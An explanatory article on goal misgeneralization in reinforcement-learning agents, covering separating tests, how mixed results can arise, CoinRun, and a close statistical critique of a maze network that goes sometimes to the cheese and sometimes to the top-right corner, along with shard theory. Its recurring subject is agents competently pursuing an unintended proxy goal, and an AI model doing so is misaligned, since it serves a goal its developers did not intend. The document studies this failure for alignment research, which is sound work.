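# When an AI agent follows neither of two candidate goals consistently

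## What a separating test is and what counts as a mixed result

A separating test puts a trained AI agent in situations where two goals that always coincided during training require different actions, and the experimenter records what the agent does. Many agents follow one of the two goals throughout. In a mixed result, the agent goes for one target in some test cases and the other target in the rest, so neither goal accounts for all of its actions. To explain what this can and cannot reveal about an agent, we need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and reward.

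The agent is a program that receives an observation at each step, such as the image on a game screen, and takes an action, such as a move to the left. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. For example, the policy might put 0.9 on "right" and 0.1 on "up", and the computer then picks one at random according to these probabilities. A rollout is one run of the agent through an environment with actions chosen this way, so two rollouts from the same starting square can diverge at the first step where more than one action is possible. The environment returns a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

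A goal here is a description of what the agent does, whereas reward is part of the training set-up. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing some task well. Under this definition, the agent need not represent the goal internally or desire it, and several goals can fit the same behaviour. A candidate goal is one that would explain the agent's behaviour in training and that the experimenter has chosen to test.

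### Why training leaves the goal open

In a game where a coin always lies at the far end of the level and touching it earns 10 points, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both candidate goals. The training algorithm works from observations, actions and rewards. If the designers had instead awarded the 10 points for reaching the end, the points would have arrived at the same step in every training run, and every update to the policy would have been identical. More training on such levels does not resolve the ambiguity, because the coin lies at the end of those levels too.

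*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution of situations available for training. Suppose that a training method may return any agent that performs optimally on those distributions, and that somewhere outside them pursuing the second objective leads to very poor results on the first. The paper proves that the method may then return an agent that optimises the second objective in new situations. It does not establish how likely this is. According to Shah and colleagues, the policy that training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it arrives at more readily) and on chance, for instance the random values of its weights before training.

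Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, sort levels by comparing the intended goal with a proxy, an unintended goal that mostly rewards the same behaviour. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, the level is non-distinguishing, and training on it gives no signal against the proxy. In a distinguishing level, some proxy-optimal policy falls short on the intended goal. An agent can still learn the proxy when a few training levels are distinguishing, because real training stops near the best possible return, not exactly at it. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1 and training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the optimum, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere is acceptable as long as no more than 2% of the training levels are distinguishing. A separating test consists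 of distinguishing levels that the experimenter holds back until training is over.

### The moved coin

In the standard demonstration, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still competently reached the end of the level, but it often missed the coin.

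This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. It differs from capability failure, in which the agent behaves incompetently in new situations and pursues no recognisable goal. CoinRun can show both. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure with an agent whose view of the game they had corrupted by changing the contrast. Similarly, Shah and colleagues turned an agent's observations of a three-dimensional world upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map.

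The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using two learned models, one of how the world responds to actions and one of how much reward each state brings. Improving the world model will probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

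Langosco and colleagues used a method from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to calculate how likely a recorded path is to be goal-directed. The method compares two explanations: the path comes from something that pursues a goal, with occasional errors, or from a "device", a table of reactions to whatever lies directly ahead. In a small grid world, paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting square.

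In CoinRun, a policy that is blind to the coin will still sometimes bump into it, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by treating the coin as invisible. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, although the coin was at the end of every level it trained on. The coin may therefore still have had some influence on the agent, but the difference between the two rates does not show what kind. Later summaries tend to omit this detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which still uses the agent as its example of goal misgeneralization, describes it as ignoring the coin; "mostly ignoring" would be closer to the measurements. Moving the coin also does not show which unintended goal the agent followed. A further experiment, in which the agent could pass through the end wall, bears on that question.

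The agents' behavior does seem to depend on the coincidence in training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the moved coin far more often.

### What a percentage leaves out

Both definitions leave some cases out. Friedl and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to capably pursue some other objective throughout the new situations. An agent can be competent in every run and still not meet this definition if the objective that fits one run does not fit the next.

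An early example is Monster Gridworld, a game in which Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting apples and penalised it for colliding with monsters. Shields were useful only for protection against monsters. The agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so its training fitted both "prefer shields always" and "prefer shields while monsters are present". In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early. It then collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not always prefer shields, and Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of the spectrum between the two. Their figures are averages over 100 episodes, which could come from an agent that divided its time between shields and apples in every episode, or from one that chased shields in some episodes and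 apples in others.

The same problem arises whenever the result of a separating test is reported as a single number. If a test offers two targets, A and B, and 60% of the runs go to A, at least four different patterns of behaviour could have produced that figure.

The agent may switch with a measurable condition such as distance. In that case, it always goes to A when A is near and to B when A is far, and the 60% only reflects how many of the test mazes had A near. Testing it on new mazes where A is mostly far away would lower the figure without any change in the agent. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that goes to a piece of cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Features of the maze help to predict its choice, and they take this as evidence that the situation, rather than chance,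 determines the target.

An agent may also alternate between runs of the same test case. Its policy assigns probabilities to actions, so from an identical start it may reach A in one run and B in the next. Only repeated runs of the same maze can reveal this. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested each of their agents on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair, and recorded the fraction of runs in which the agent reached each object first. This fraction works well enough for their aim of predicting preferences from an agent's training history, but it doesn't separate the effect of the maze from the effect of random sampling.

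Third, the agent may change targets within one run, setting out for A, then turning round halfway and finishing at B. Langosco and colleagues saw something like this in a game where keys open chests and only opened chests earn reward. Their agent occasionally broke off and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory display, with chests still unopened. A tally of endpoints, or of which object the agent touched first, misses such turns. The turns also distort the calculation that separates agents from devices. If A and B lie in opposite directions, half the walk counts as a string of errors against either goal, and the run can look as if it had no goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore allow the goal to change during a run, with a probability of 1/(t+1) at step t, so that a system that rarely switches still counts as an agent. Langosco and colleagues left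 this allowance out of their version.

Finally, the runs may come from separately trained copies of an agent that behave differently. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze. The agents differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting values and the sequence of training mazes. Each was tested on the same 1,000 mazes, which held a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents more often went to the line, others more often went to the gem, and most could still navigate well.

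The table uses invented counts for ten mazes, six with A near and four with A far, with ten runs in each maze. In the first three rows, a single agent makes all 100 runs. In the last row, ten copies each run every maze once.

| Pattern | Runs ending at A, near mazes (of 60) | Runs ending at A, far mazes (of 40) | Total | Where the pattern shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching with distance | 60 | 0 | 60% | Near mazes against far mazes |
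| Alternation between runs | 36 | 24 | 60% | Repeats of one maze: 6 of 10 go straight to A, 4 straight to B |
| Change of target within a run | 36 | 24 | 60% | The path: all 100 runs set out for A, 40 turn off to B |
| Disagreement between copies | 36 | 24 | 60% | Copy by copy: six always go to A, four never do |

Splitting the runs by distance identifies only the switching agent. The other three rows stay identical until the experimenter also looks at repeats, whole paths and individual copies. Real agents can also combine these patterns. For example, whether an agent turns off toward B halfway may depend on how close its path passes to B.

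Disagreement between copies is different in kind from the other mixed results, because each copy has its own network and its own policy. Six of the ten invented copies followed one candidate goal in every test case, and the other four followed the other goal in every test case. Any one of them, tested alone, would have given a clean result. The 60% figure for going to A therefore describes the training procedure rather than any single policy. It is a rough estimate, from only ten copies, of the chance that another training run would produce an agent that goes to A. The disagreement isn't surprising if training leaves the goal open, since separate runs can then produce different policies.

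A mixed result is the outcome of a separating test in which a single agent follows neither candidate goal consistently across the test cases. The agent may switch goals depending on a condition, alternate between them, or change targets mid-run. A split between copies, where different copies follow different goals, is not a mixed result, though both can occur in the same group of agents. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested their 100 agents with a red line in place of the green one, most strongly preferred the yellow gem, but several each gave a mixed result, showing no preference for either object while still navigating well.

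Accidents can also make a result look mixed. An agent heading for one object may step on the other by accident, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that this happened in about 20% of runs when they made the second object invisible. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference. If the accident rate is the same in both directions, an agent that always heads for A scores 80% and one that always heads for B scores 20%, so an observed 60% corresponds to heading for A in two thirds of the runs (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6). Runs that reach neither target need to be counted separately, as Brown and Young do for episodes that hit the 200-step limit, so that capability failures don't distort the count.

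Once each copy's results have been separated and accidents excluded, a mixed result has three possible explanations. The agent may have several tendencies, which are learned influences on its decisions that each push toward one kind of outcome and are stronger in some situations than in others. Shard theory, an account of how training forms values, calls these shards. The agent may instead have a single goal that was not among the candidates and that favors A in some test cases and B in others. Or a fault in the test or the training may have produced the mixture, in which case the results are a poor guide to the agent's goals.

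## The maze agent that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner

The most closely measured case of mixed behavior is a maze-solving network that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The agent, drawn as a mouse, earns reward by reaching the cheese, which was always near that corner in training. Mini and colleagues recorded whether the agent reached the cheese in more than 5,000 mazes and tried to predict this from each maze's layout. Any explanation of the agent has to fit the pattern they found, but the evidence for some parts of that pattern is much stronger than for others.

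### Training and test

The agent is one of 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, which differed in where the cheese could be during training. For network n, the game placed the cheese at random on an open square in the top-right n × n area of the maze. Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 procedurally generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points and ended the episode. Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5, using test mazes where the cheese could be anywhere.

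The largest mazes fill a grid of 25 × 25 squares. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, sees the whole maze at every step as a small colour image, and can move in four directions or stay still. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and no memory, so its action probabilities depend only on the current image.

The two candidate goals are "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner". For network 1 they coincided exactly in training, because the cheese was always on the corner square. For network 5 they coincided less closely, because an agent that always walked to the corner square would have missed the cheese, and lost reward, whenever the cheese lay on a side branch nearby. Still, both goals usually required the same moves from the bottom left until near the end of the route.

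In the test mazes, the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner can split much earlier. In one maze from an online post that Mini and colleagues published before the paper, the agent heads for the corner even from three squares north of the cheese.

### Mazes that force a choice

The mazes contain no loops, so there is exactly one direct route between any two squares. The routes from the start to the cheese and to the corner overlap at first, then split at a square called the decision square. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. An agent that collects the cheese in one of these mazes could be following either goal.

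Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 mazes at random and recorded one rollout in each. They discarded the mazes without a decision square. They also discarded those with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, because they wanted to test placements the agent had not met in training. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 rollouts.

The earlier post gives a lower figure for the same network, 69.1%. Both figures are for mazes with a decision square, but they come from different random samples. The 69.1% seems to refer to the mazes that Mini and colleagues set aside to check their predictions, which numbered at most 2,000. In a sample of that size, chance alone typically shifts the share by a percentage point or more. The share over all mazes would probably be higher, since both samples leave out the mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner.

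### Predicting the outcome from three distances

If the agent chose at random, with the same odds in every maze, no feature of the maze would help predict the outcome. The best strategy would be to guess "cheese" every time, which would be right in 71.4% of cases. More accurate predictions than that would show that the situation influences the choice.

The researchers used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It gives each maze a score,

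z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

where x₁, x₂ and so on are measured features of the maze. The number b₀ is the intercept, and the other b's are coefficients, one for each feature. The score becomes a probability through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 0 means a 50% chance of cheese, and a higher score means a higher chance. The fitting procedure looks for the values of b that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Mini and colleagues added a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, known as L1 regularization, which pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. They fitted the formula to 80% of the rollouts, counted how often it predicted the other 20% correctly, and averaged over ten random divisions of the data.

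They began with 11 features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks such as the cheese, the decision square and the corner, each measured both in a straight line and in steps. The last was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the grid. Six of the 11 predicted with more than 71.4% accuracy on their own. All six were distances from the cheese to the corner or the decision square, and the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of them was greater. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help on its own by either measure.

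Three of the six distances held up in later checks. Predictions based on these three were right in 82.4% of cases, up from 71.4%.

| Distance | Accuracy with this distance alone | Coefficient when all three are used | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
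| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Leaving out the distance between cheese and corner lowers accuracy the most, by 6.5 percentage points. Leaving out either the step count or the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers it by only 0.5 or 0.7 points, which is five to seven rollouts out of the thousand or so in each held-out set. Each omission has little effect because a cheese that is many steps away is usually also far away in a straight line, so the remaining measurement gives most of the same information. The distance from decision square to cheese still matters, since using both measurements instead of neither raises accuracy from 77.3% to 82.4%.

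With all six distances, accuracy rises to 84.1%. The researchers preferred the version with three because they did not think the other three had a meaningful interpretation.

The result is good evidence that the agent's choice is not a coin toss with fixed odds. Mini and colleagues chose the three distances partly using the same rollouts on which they report the 82.4%, which can inflate the figure slightly. But with only 11 features and more than 5,000 rollouts, this could hardly produce a gain of 11 points.

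### A worked example

With the published coefficients, the formula for three distances is

z = 1.355 − 1.405 × (cheese to corner) − 0.577 × (steps to cheese) − 0.516 × (straight line to cheese),

where the last two distances start from the decision square. These numbers make sense only if the distances are standardised, which means that 0 stands for the average distance in the sample and 1 for one standard deviation above it. They cannot be counts of squares. The sample excludes cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares, so the cheese is always at least five squares from the corner. In raw squares, the score could then never exceed 1.355 − 1.405 × 5 = −5.67, and the predicted chance of cheese would be below 1% in every maze. The agent in fact reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. With standardised distances that follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the same coefficients imply an overall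 rate of about 71%.

In a maze where all three distances are average, the score is 1.355 and the chance that the agent goes to the cheese is about 80%. If all three are one standard deviation shorter, the score rises to 1.355 + 1.405 + 0.577 + 0.516 = 3.853 and the chance to 98%. If all three are one standard deviation longer, the score falls to −1.143 and the chance to 24%. Lengthening only the distance between the cheese and the corner by one standard deviation lowers the chance from 80% to 49%. Lengthening only the two distances from the decision square by one standard deviation each lowers it to 57%.

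These percentages show how the formula works, but they are not reliable measurements of how strongly each distance affects the agent. Mini and colleagues warn against relying on the size of the coefficients, which varies in their own results for the same network. The coefficient for steps to the cheese is −0.577 with three distances in the formula and −1.200 with six. When they fitted the three-distance formula to a smaller sample of about 550 mazes, it was −0.348, and the straight-line distance to the cheese had a larger coefficient than the number of steps. The researchers put more weight on whether a coefficient keeps its sign.

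### Why overlapping distances are a problem

Even the sign of a coefficient can mislead when predictors are strongly correlated. For example, a formula might include a route's length in both metres and paces. If the agent tends to avoid longer routes, the whole effect could be assigned to metres or to paces, or metres could get a strongly negative coefficient and paces a smaller positive one. All of these versions would predict almost equally well, and chance variation in the sample would determine which one resulted. If it were the last, someone who read the coefficients literally might conclude that the agent is attracted to routes with more paces.

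The six distances overlap in this way. A common measure of such overlap is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning sign. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner has a factor of about 108, mainly because it is nearly the same as another distance on the list, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5 × 5 corner region. The uncertainty in its coefficient is therefore about ten times as large as it would be with unrelated predictors. Both distances from the decision square to the cheese have factors slightly above 5. Dropping the other distances would still leave these two with factors of about 4.6, because the correlation between them is 0.886.

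A reader had raised the issue under the earlier post, and the researchers responded with several checks. They refitted the formula with six distances on 2,000 random divisions of the data, and only the three distances in the table kept the same sign every time. (The paper prints the coefficient for the straight line from decision square to cheese as +0.523. A minus sign is probably missing, because this distance has a negative effect in the rest of the analysis.) They also fitted formulas using 200 random subsets of the predictors. According to the paper, none of the three distances changed sign there either. But in their reply under the post, Mini and colleagues report a few sign changes for the distance between cheese and corner, in subsets drawn from a larger set of variables, and none for the two distances from the decision square.

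The most informative check was a second batch of 10,000 rollouts, which reproduced most of the analysis. In some regressions on this batch, however, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese did not improve the predictions. The paper mentions the second batch only as confirmation of its conclusions, but the exception appears in the discussion under the post.

This matters because the straight-line distance is the most surprising of the three. The agent has to walk around walls, so the number of steps to the cheese should affect an efficient agent's choice, but the straight-line distance should not. Before the project began, one of the researchers had proposed testing for this effect on the basis of shard theory, and a prediction made in advance deserves some credit. However, Mini and colleagues conclude in the main text that being visually close to the cheese activates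 the agent's pursuit of it, which is a stronger claim than the data support. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they have strong confidence that the number of steps influences the choice but only suspect that the straight-line distance does too.

### A sign that may not be an artefact

The earlier post reported a formula with four distances, which was right in 83.3% of cases. The fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the top-right 5 × 5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a decision close to the corner is more like the ones the agent faced in training. The result puzzled them, and they suspected that it came from the simplicity of their statistical model.

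A similar reversal appears in the formula with six distances. The coefficient for the number of steps from the cheese to the corner is negative when that distance is used alone, but +1.142 when it is used with the others. Mini and colleagues take such reversals as a sign that the extra variables have no interpretable influence on the agent.

Another possible explanation comes from the geometry of the mazes. They have no loops, so the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square. Its length is the distance from the cheese to the decision square plus the distance from there to the corner. The formula already includes the first distance, so the total adds only the second. A positive coefficient would then mean that the agent goes for the cheese more often when the corner is far away. One reader of the earlier post made much the same suggestion about the fourth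 distance. If a long walk to the cheese makes the agent less likely to go there, a long walk to the corner should also make it less likely to go to the corner. Discounting of later rewards would have the same effect.

The positive sign doesn't prove this, since the straight-line distances in the same formula overlap with the number of steps. But we would expect the sign to change here even if the influence is real, so the change is a weak reason to set the variable aside.

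### Mazes edited by hand

Correlations between distances and choices could also reflect some other property of the maze that varies with both. To test the effect of distance more directly, the researchers edited mazes and looked at how the policy's probabilities changed.

In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distance from that square to either the cheese or the corner. The policy became far less likely to turn toward the cheese. They read the probabilities directly from the network instead of sampling a run, so the result does not depend on the agent completing the longer route without a mistake. This is better evidence for the effect of step distance than the regression, where including step distance raises accuracy by half a point.

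The earlier post compares two mazes that differ in how far the cheese is from the top-right corner. In the first, the agent makes a detour of four squares to get the cheese on its way to the corner. In the second, where the cheese is further from the corner, the agent won't make a detour of two squares, even though the cheese is closer to its path both in steps and in a straight line. In the discussion, one of the researchers was confident that the position of the cheese relative to the corner has a real effect, but did not strongly believe that the network uses this exact distance.

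A few hand-picked examples cannot show how often such effects occur. Together with the regression, they make a good case that the number of steps to the cheese and how close the cheese is to the corner both influence where the agent goes. The case that the straight-line distance from the decision square matters is much weaker.

### The other networks

If the pattern were an accident of one training run, it should disappear in the other networks. Mini and colleagues fitted the same three distances for networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. They left out networks 1 and 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

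The distance between cheese and corner had a negative coefficient in all 13 networks, ranging from −1.212 to −2.286. The number of steps from decision square to cheese also had a negative coefficient in all 13, ranging from −0.276 to −1.606. But the coefficient for the straight-line distance from decision square to cheese was negative in only nine networks, exactly zero in three (networks 3, 11 and 12) and positive in one (network 14). In three of the nine, it was closer to zero than −0.12.

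A zero coefficient here does not prove that the distance has no effect, because the L1 penalty tends to keep one of two overlapping predictors and discard the other, especially in small samples. But the results are consistent with the second batch of rollouts from network 5, where the same distance sometimes added nothing.

Network 15 trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 15 × 15 squares, which cover the whole of any maze up to that size. Its coefficient for the distance between cheese and corner was still −1.726, larger in magnitude than network 5's in the same comparison (−1.278). These coefficients do not show how often each network reached the cheese, because a network that nearly always succeeds can have its few failures concentrated in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

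### What the regression leaves unexplained

Predictions based on three distances are still wrong for about 920 of the 5,239 rollouts. Some of these misses must be due to chance. If the policy has a 60% chance of going to the cheese in a maze, even someone who knew that and predicted the cheese would be wrong 40% of the time. Other misses may come from features the researchers did not measure, such as the arrangement of walls around the decision square. One rollout per maze is not enough to tell these two causes apart, or to show how often the agent would choose differently in the same maze.

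The formula also assumes that each additional unit of distance changes the score by the same amount. In the discussion under the earlier post, Mini and colleagues shared maps of how often the agent found the cheese at different positions relative to the corner, based on 10,000 mazes with a decision square. The agent always succeeded inside the 5 × 5 training region. Outside it, success clearly depended on position, but not linearly. Some of the apparent randomness in the regression may therefore come from fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. A good fit also does not show what computation inside the network produces the choice. The team investigated that question by altering the network's activations.

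Finally, the regression predicts only whether the agent reaches the cheese, so its 82.4% figure doesn't show where the agent went in the roughly 1,500 runs that missed it. Not all of those runs ended at the corner. Mini and colleagues note that in certain mazes the agent goes to neither target, and in some it heads toward the top right but stops short of the corner. They had at first dismissed such cases as exceptions, but by the time of the earlier post they had concluded that the agent's goals were richer than a combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

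## First reading: several tendencies whose strength depends on the situation

On this reading, the agent in the maze has one tendency to go to the cheese and another to go to the corner, and it follows whichever is stronger in its current situation. Mini and colleagues favour this explanation and describe their network as having multiple goals that depend on context. The idea comes from shard theory, which began as an account of human values.

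### How rewards build tendencies

Pope, Turner and colleagues set out shard theory in *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of online posts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The sight triggers reward in the brain, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active around friends and much less active elsewhere.

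This can happen even if the person doesn't want the reward itself. Reward changes the learner, and what the learner ends up pursuing depends on which thoughts or computations came before the reward. "Reward is not the optimization target", one of the original posts, makes this point in its title.

Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) applies the theory to artificial agents as well as humans, and aims to explain how the values a system learns depend on which events earned it reward. Similarly, in a 2023 episode with Pope, the host of the podcast AXRP introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. Mini and colleagues draw two main claims from the theory, that a trained agent will have several goals that become active in different contexts, and that we can predict which goal will be active from the rewards the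 agent received in similar situations in the past.

### From the training mazes to the test mazes

We know the maze network's training history, so we can derive a prediction from it. For most of each route, the way to the cheese was also the way to the corner. Moves along this stretch led to reward and supported a tendency toward the corner as much as one toward the cheese.

The two routes usually split only inside the 5 × 5 region that held the cheese. Moving toward the cheese and away from the corner therefore earned reward almost only when the agent was close to the cheese and both were close to the corner. If a tendency is strongest in situations like those in which it earned reward, cheese-seeking should weaken at test as the agent gets farther from the cheese or the corner, or as the cheese gets farther from the corner. It should weaken gradually, because situations can be more or less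 similar. The tendency to move toward the corner should not weaken in this way, because it led to reward from every distance.

The researchers also expected more than one kind of distance to matter. In training, a cheese that was a few steps away was usually also nearby in the image. The reward therefore could not distinguish between the two kinds of closeness, so both might affect the network's choices.

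The regression supports the predictions about the first two distances, but not the one about the distance from the agent to the corner. The two correct predictions are also less impressive than they look, because the researchers had watched videos of the agent before they made these predictions. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese, the only one they had proposed testing in advance, has the weakest support.

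A reader of the online post asked why the distance between cheese and corner should matter, given that the network consists mainly of convolutional layers. These layers apply the same filter everywhere in the image, so a filter that detects cheese near the corner should also detect it elsewhere. Mini and colleagues replied that, by this reasoning, the agent's tendency to go to the top right should also be surprising. The reply is fair because the layers at the end of the network can treat different positions differently. But the reader's question shows that to predict the agent's behavior, we need to know which situations the network treats as similar, as well as its training history.

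In the same discussion, the researchers dispute the common view that training selects whichever policy earns the most reward, with the network's inductive biases only breaking ties. They say that if this view were right, this network should always go to the cheese, because going to the corner often earned nothing. They add that "go to the top-right 5 × 5 squares" cannot be the goal that earned full reward, because it doesn't specify what the agent does once it gets there.

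The second point is sound, but the first is overstated. A policy that heads for the top right and turns toward cheese when it is close would also have collected the cheese in nearly every training maze, so selecting for reward does not favour a policy that always goes to the cheese over this one.

### A model with two weights

A small model makes the explanation more precise. Suppose that the agent gives each possible move a the score

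S(a) = w_C · c(a) + w_K · k(a),

where c(a) is 1 if the move leads toward the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, and k(a) is the same for the corner. The weights w_C and w_K are the strengths of the two tendencies in the current situation. The scores become probabilities through P(a) = exp(S(a)) / Σ exp(S(b)), where the sum runs over all possible moves b. If we ignore moves toward neither target, the chance that the agent turns toward the cheese at the decision square is

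P(cheese) = 1 / (1 + exp(w_K − w_C)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that w_K is 2 everywhere and w_C = 6 − 0.15d − 0.15q, where d is the number of steps from the agent to the cheese and q is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. When both distances are short, with d = 4 and q = 8, w_C is 6 − 0.6 − 1.2 = 4.2, and the agent turns toward the cheese with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(4.2 − 2))), or 90%. When both are longer, with d = 12 and q = 20, w_C is 6 − 1.8 − 3 = 1.2, and the probability falls to 31%.

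The difference is much larger for whole runs. The maze network has no memory, so the agent chooses again at each square whether to go on toward the cheese or turn back. In the far case, the first step toward the cheese reduces d to 11, but the chance of going on is still only 34%, so the agent will probably turn back long before it reaches the cheese. The last column of the table shows the chance of reaching the cheese if a run counts as lost once the agent steps from the decision square toward the corner.

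| Case | Steps to cheese (d) | Cheese to corner (q) | w_C | First move toward cheese | Run reaches cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of training | 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 97% | 97% |
| Near | 4 | 8 | 4.2 | 90% | 89% |
| Near the agent, far from the corner | 4 | 20 | 2.4 | 60% | 43% |
| Far | 12 | 20 | 1.2 | 31% | 1% |

Weights that change gradually can therefore produce behaviour that looks like a switch. When the cheese is 20 squares from the corner, the two tendencies balance between six and seven steps from the cheese. When it is closer than that, the agent is more likely to continue towards the cheese than to turn back. The real network behaves somewhat like this in several mazes, where it goes to the cheese from nearby squares and heads for the top of the maze from everywhere else.

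The model also shows how a reward for cheese can strengthen a tendency toward the corner. The maze network was trained with PPO, a refinement of simpler methods that adjust a policy after each move according to how well the run went. In the simplest of these methods, the change in w_C after a move a is proportional to

A × (c(a) − average of c),

where A is how much better the run went than expected, and the average is taken over all possible moves, weighted by their current probabilities. The rule for w_K is the same with k in place of c.

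On the shared part of the route, a step forward leads toward both targets, so c and k are both 1. If the agent takes that step with probability 0.9 and all other moves lead toward neither target, the bracket is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for both weights, and a successful run strengthens them equally. At a fork where the agent takes the cheese branch with probability 0.6 and the corner branch with probability 0.4, choosing the cheese gives a bracket of 0.4 for w_C and −0.4 for w_K, so the cheese tendency strengthens relative to the corner tendency. In training this happened almost only near the corner, so the change applies to similar situations, and to others only as far as the network generalises.

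However, the agent's choices at a fork depend only on the difference w_C − w_K, so adding 1 to both weights doesn't change them. In this example the difference is a weighted sum of distances, the same kind of formula that Mini and colleagues fitted to the outcomes of their runs. Their regression is therefore compatible with two tendencies but can't show that there are two. A cheese tendency that fades with distance, a corner tendency that grows, and a single preference that varies with the maze could each fit the same choices.

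### Forecasts made before the results came out

Before the team published its results, Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, but most readers had only a description of the network and its training. Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they confirmed his expectations.

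For one question, five readers estimated how likely the team was to conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies "in combination", one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the corner. Their estimates were 60%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 85%. The team did reach roughly this conclusion.

This is only weak evidence for shard theory. The question was about what the team would conclude, not about what was true. A sixth reader wrote "conclude what you want" instead of giving a number. The reader who gave 65% had already talked to the team about its results. All the readers knew that the network was a case of goal misgeneralization and that a shard theory team was studying it.

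The wording also doesn't distinguish shard theory from its rivals, because readers can agree that the network combines two sub-policies and still disagree about whether it has one goal or several. Three of the five readers split their probability among a single objective that the network plans toward, several goals that depend on context, and something weirder than either. The reader who gave 70% to two sub-policies put 60% on several goals. One of those who gave 60% to two sub-policies put 20% on several goals and 70% on something weirder. The reader who was most confident in two sub-policies, at 85%, put 80% on a single objective.

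The forecasts about behaviour are more informative. One reader gave a 90% probability that, with other factors fixed, the agent would be more likely to take cheese that was closer to the corner in a straight line. The same reader gave 70% that a shorter straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese would make this more likely, 73% that fewer steps between them would, and only 35% that a shorter straight-line distance between the decision square and the corner would. These forecasts were close to what the regression later showed, including on the prediction from the shard theory derivation that failed.

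Other readers expected two tendencies but predicted a different pattern. The reader who had talked to the team thought that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter, that the number of steps would not, and that cheese-seeking might stop abruptly beyond about five squares. The measurements give stronger evidence for an effect of the number of steps than for an effect of straight-line distance. Expecting several tendencies therefore doesn't seem to be enough to predict which distances matter.

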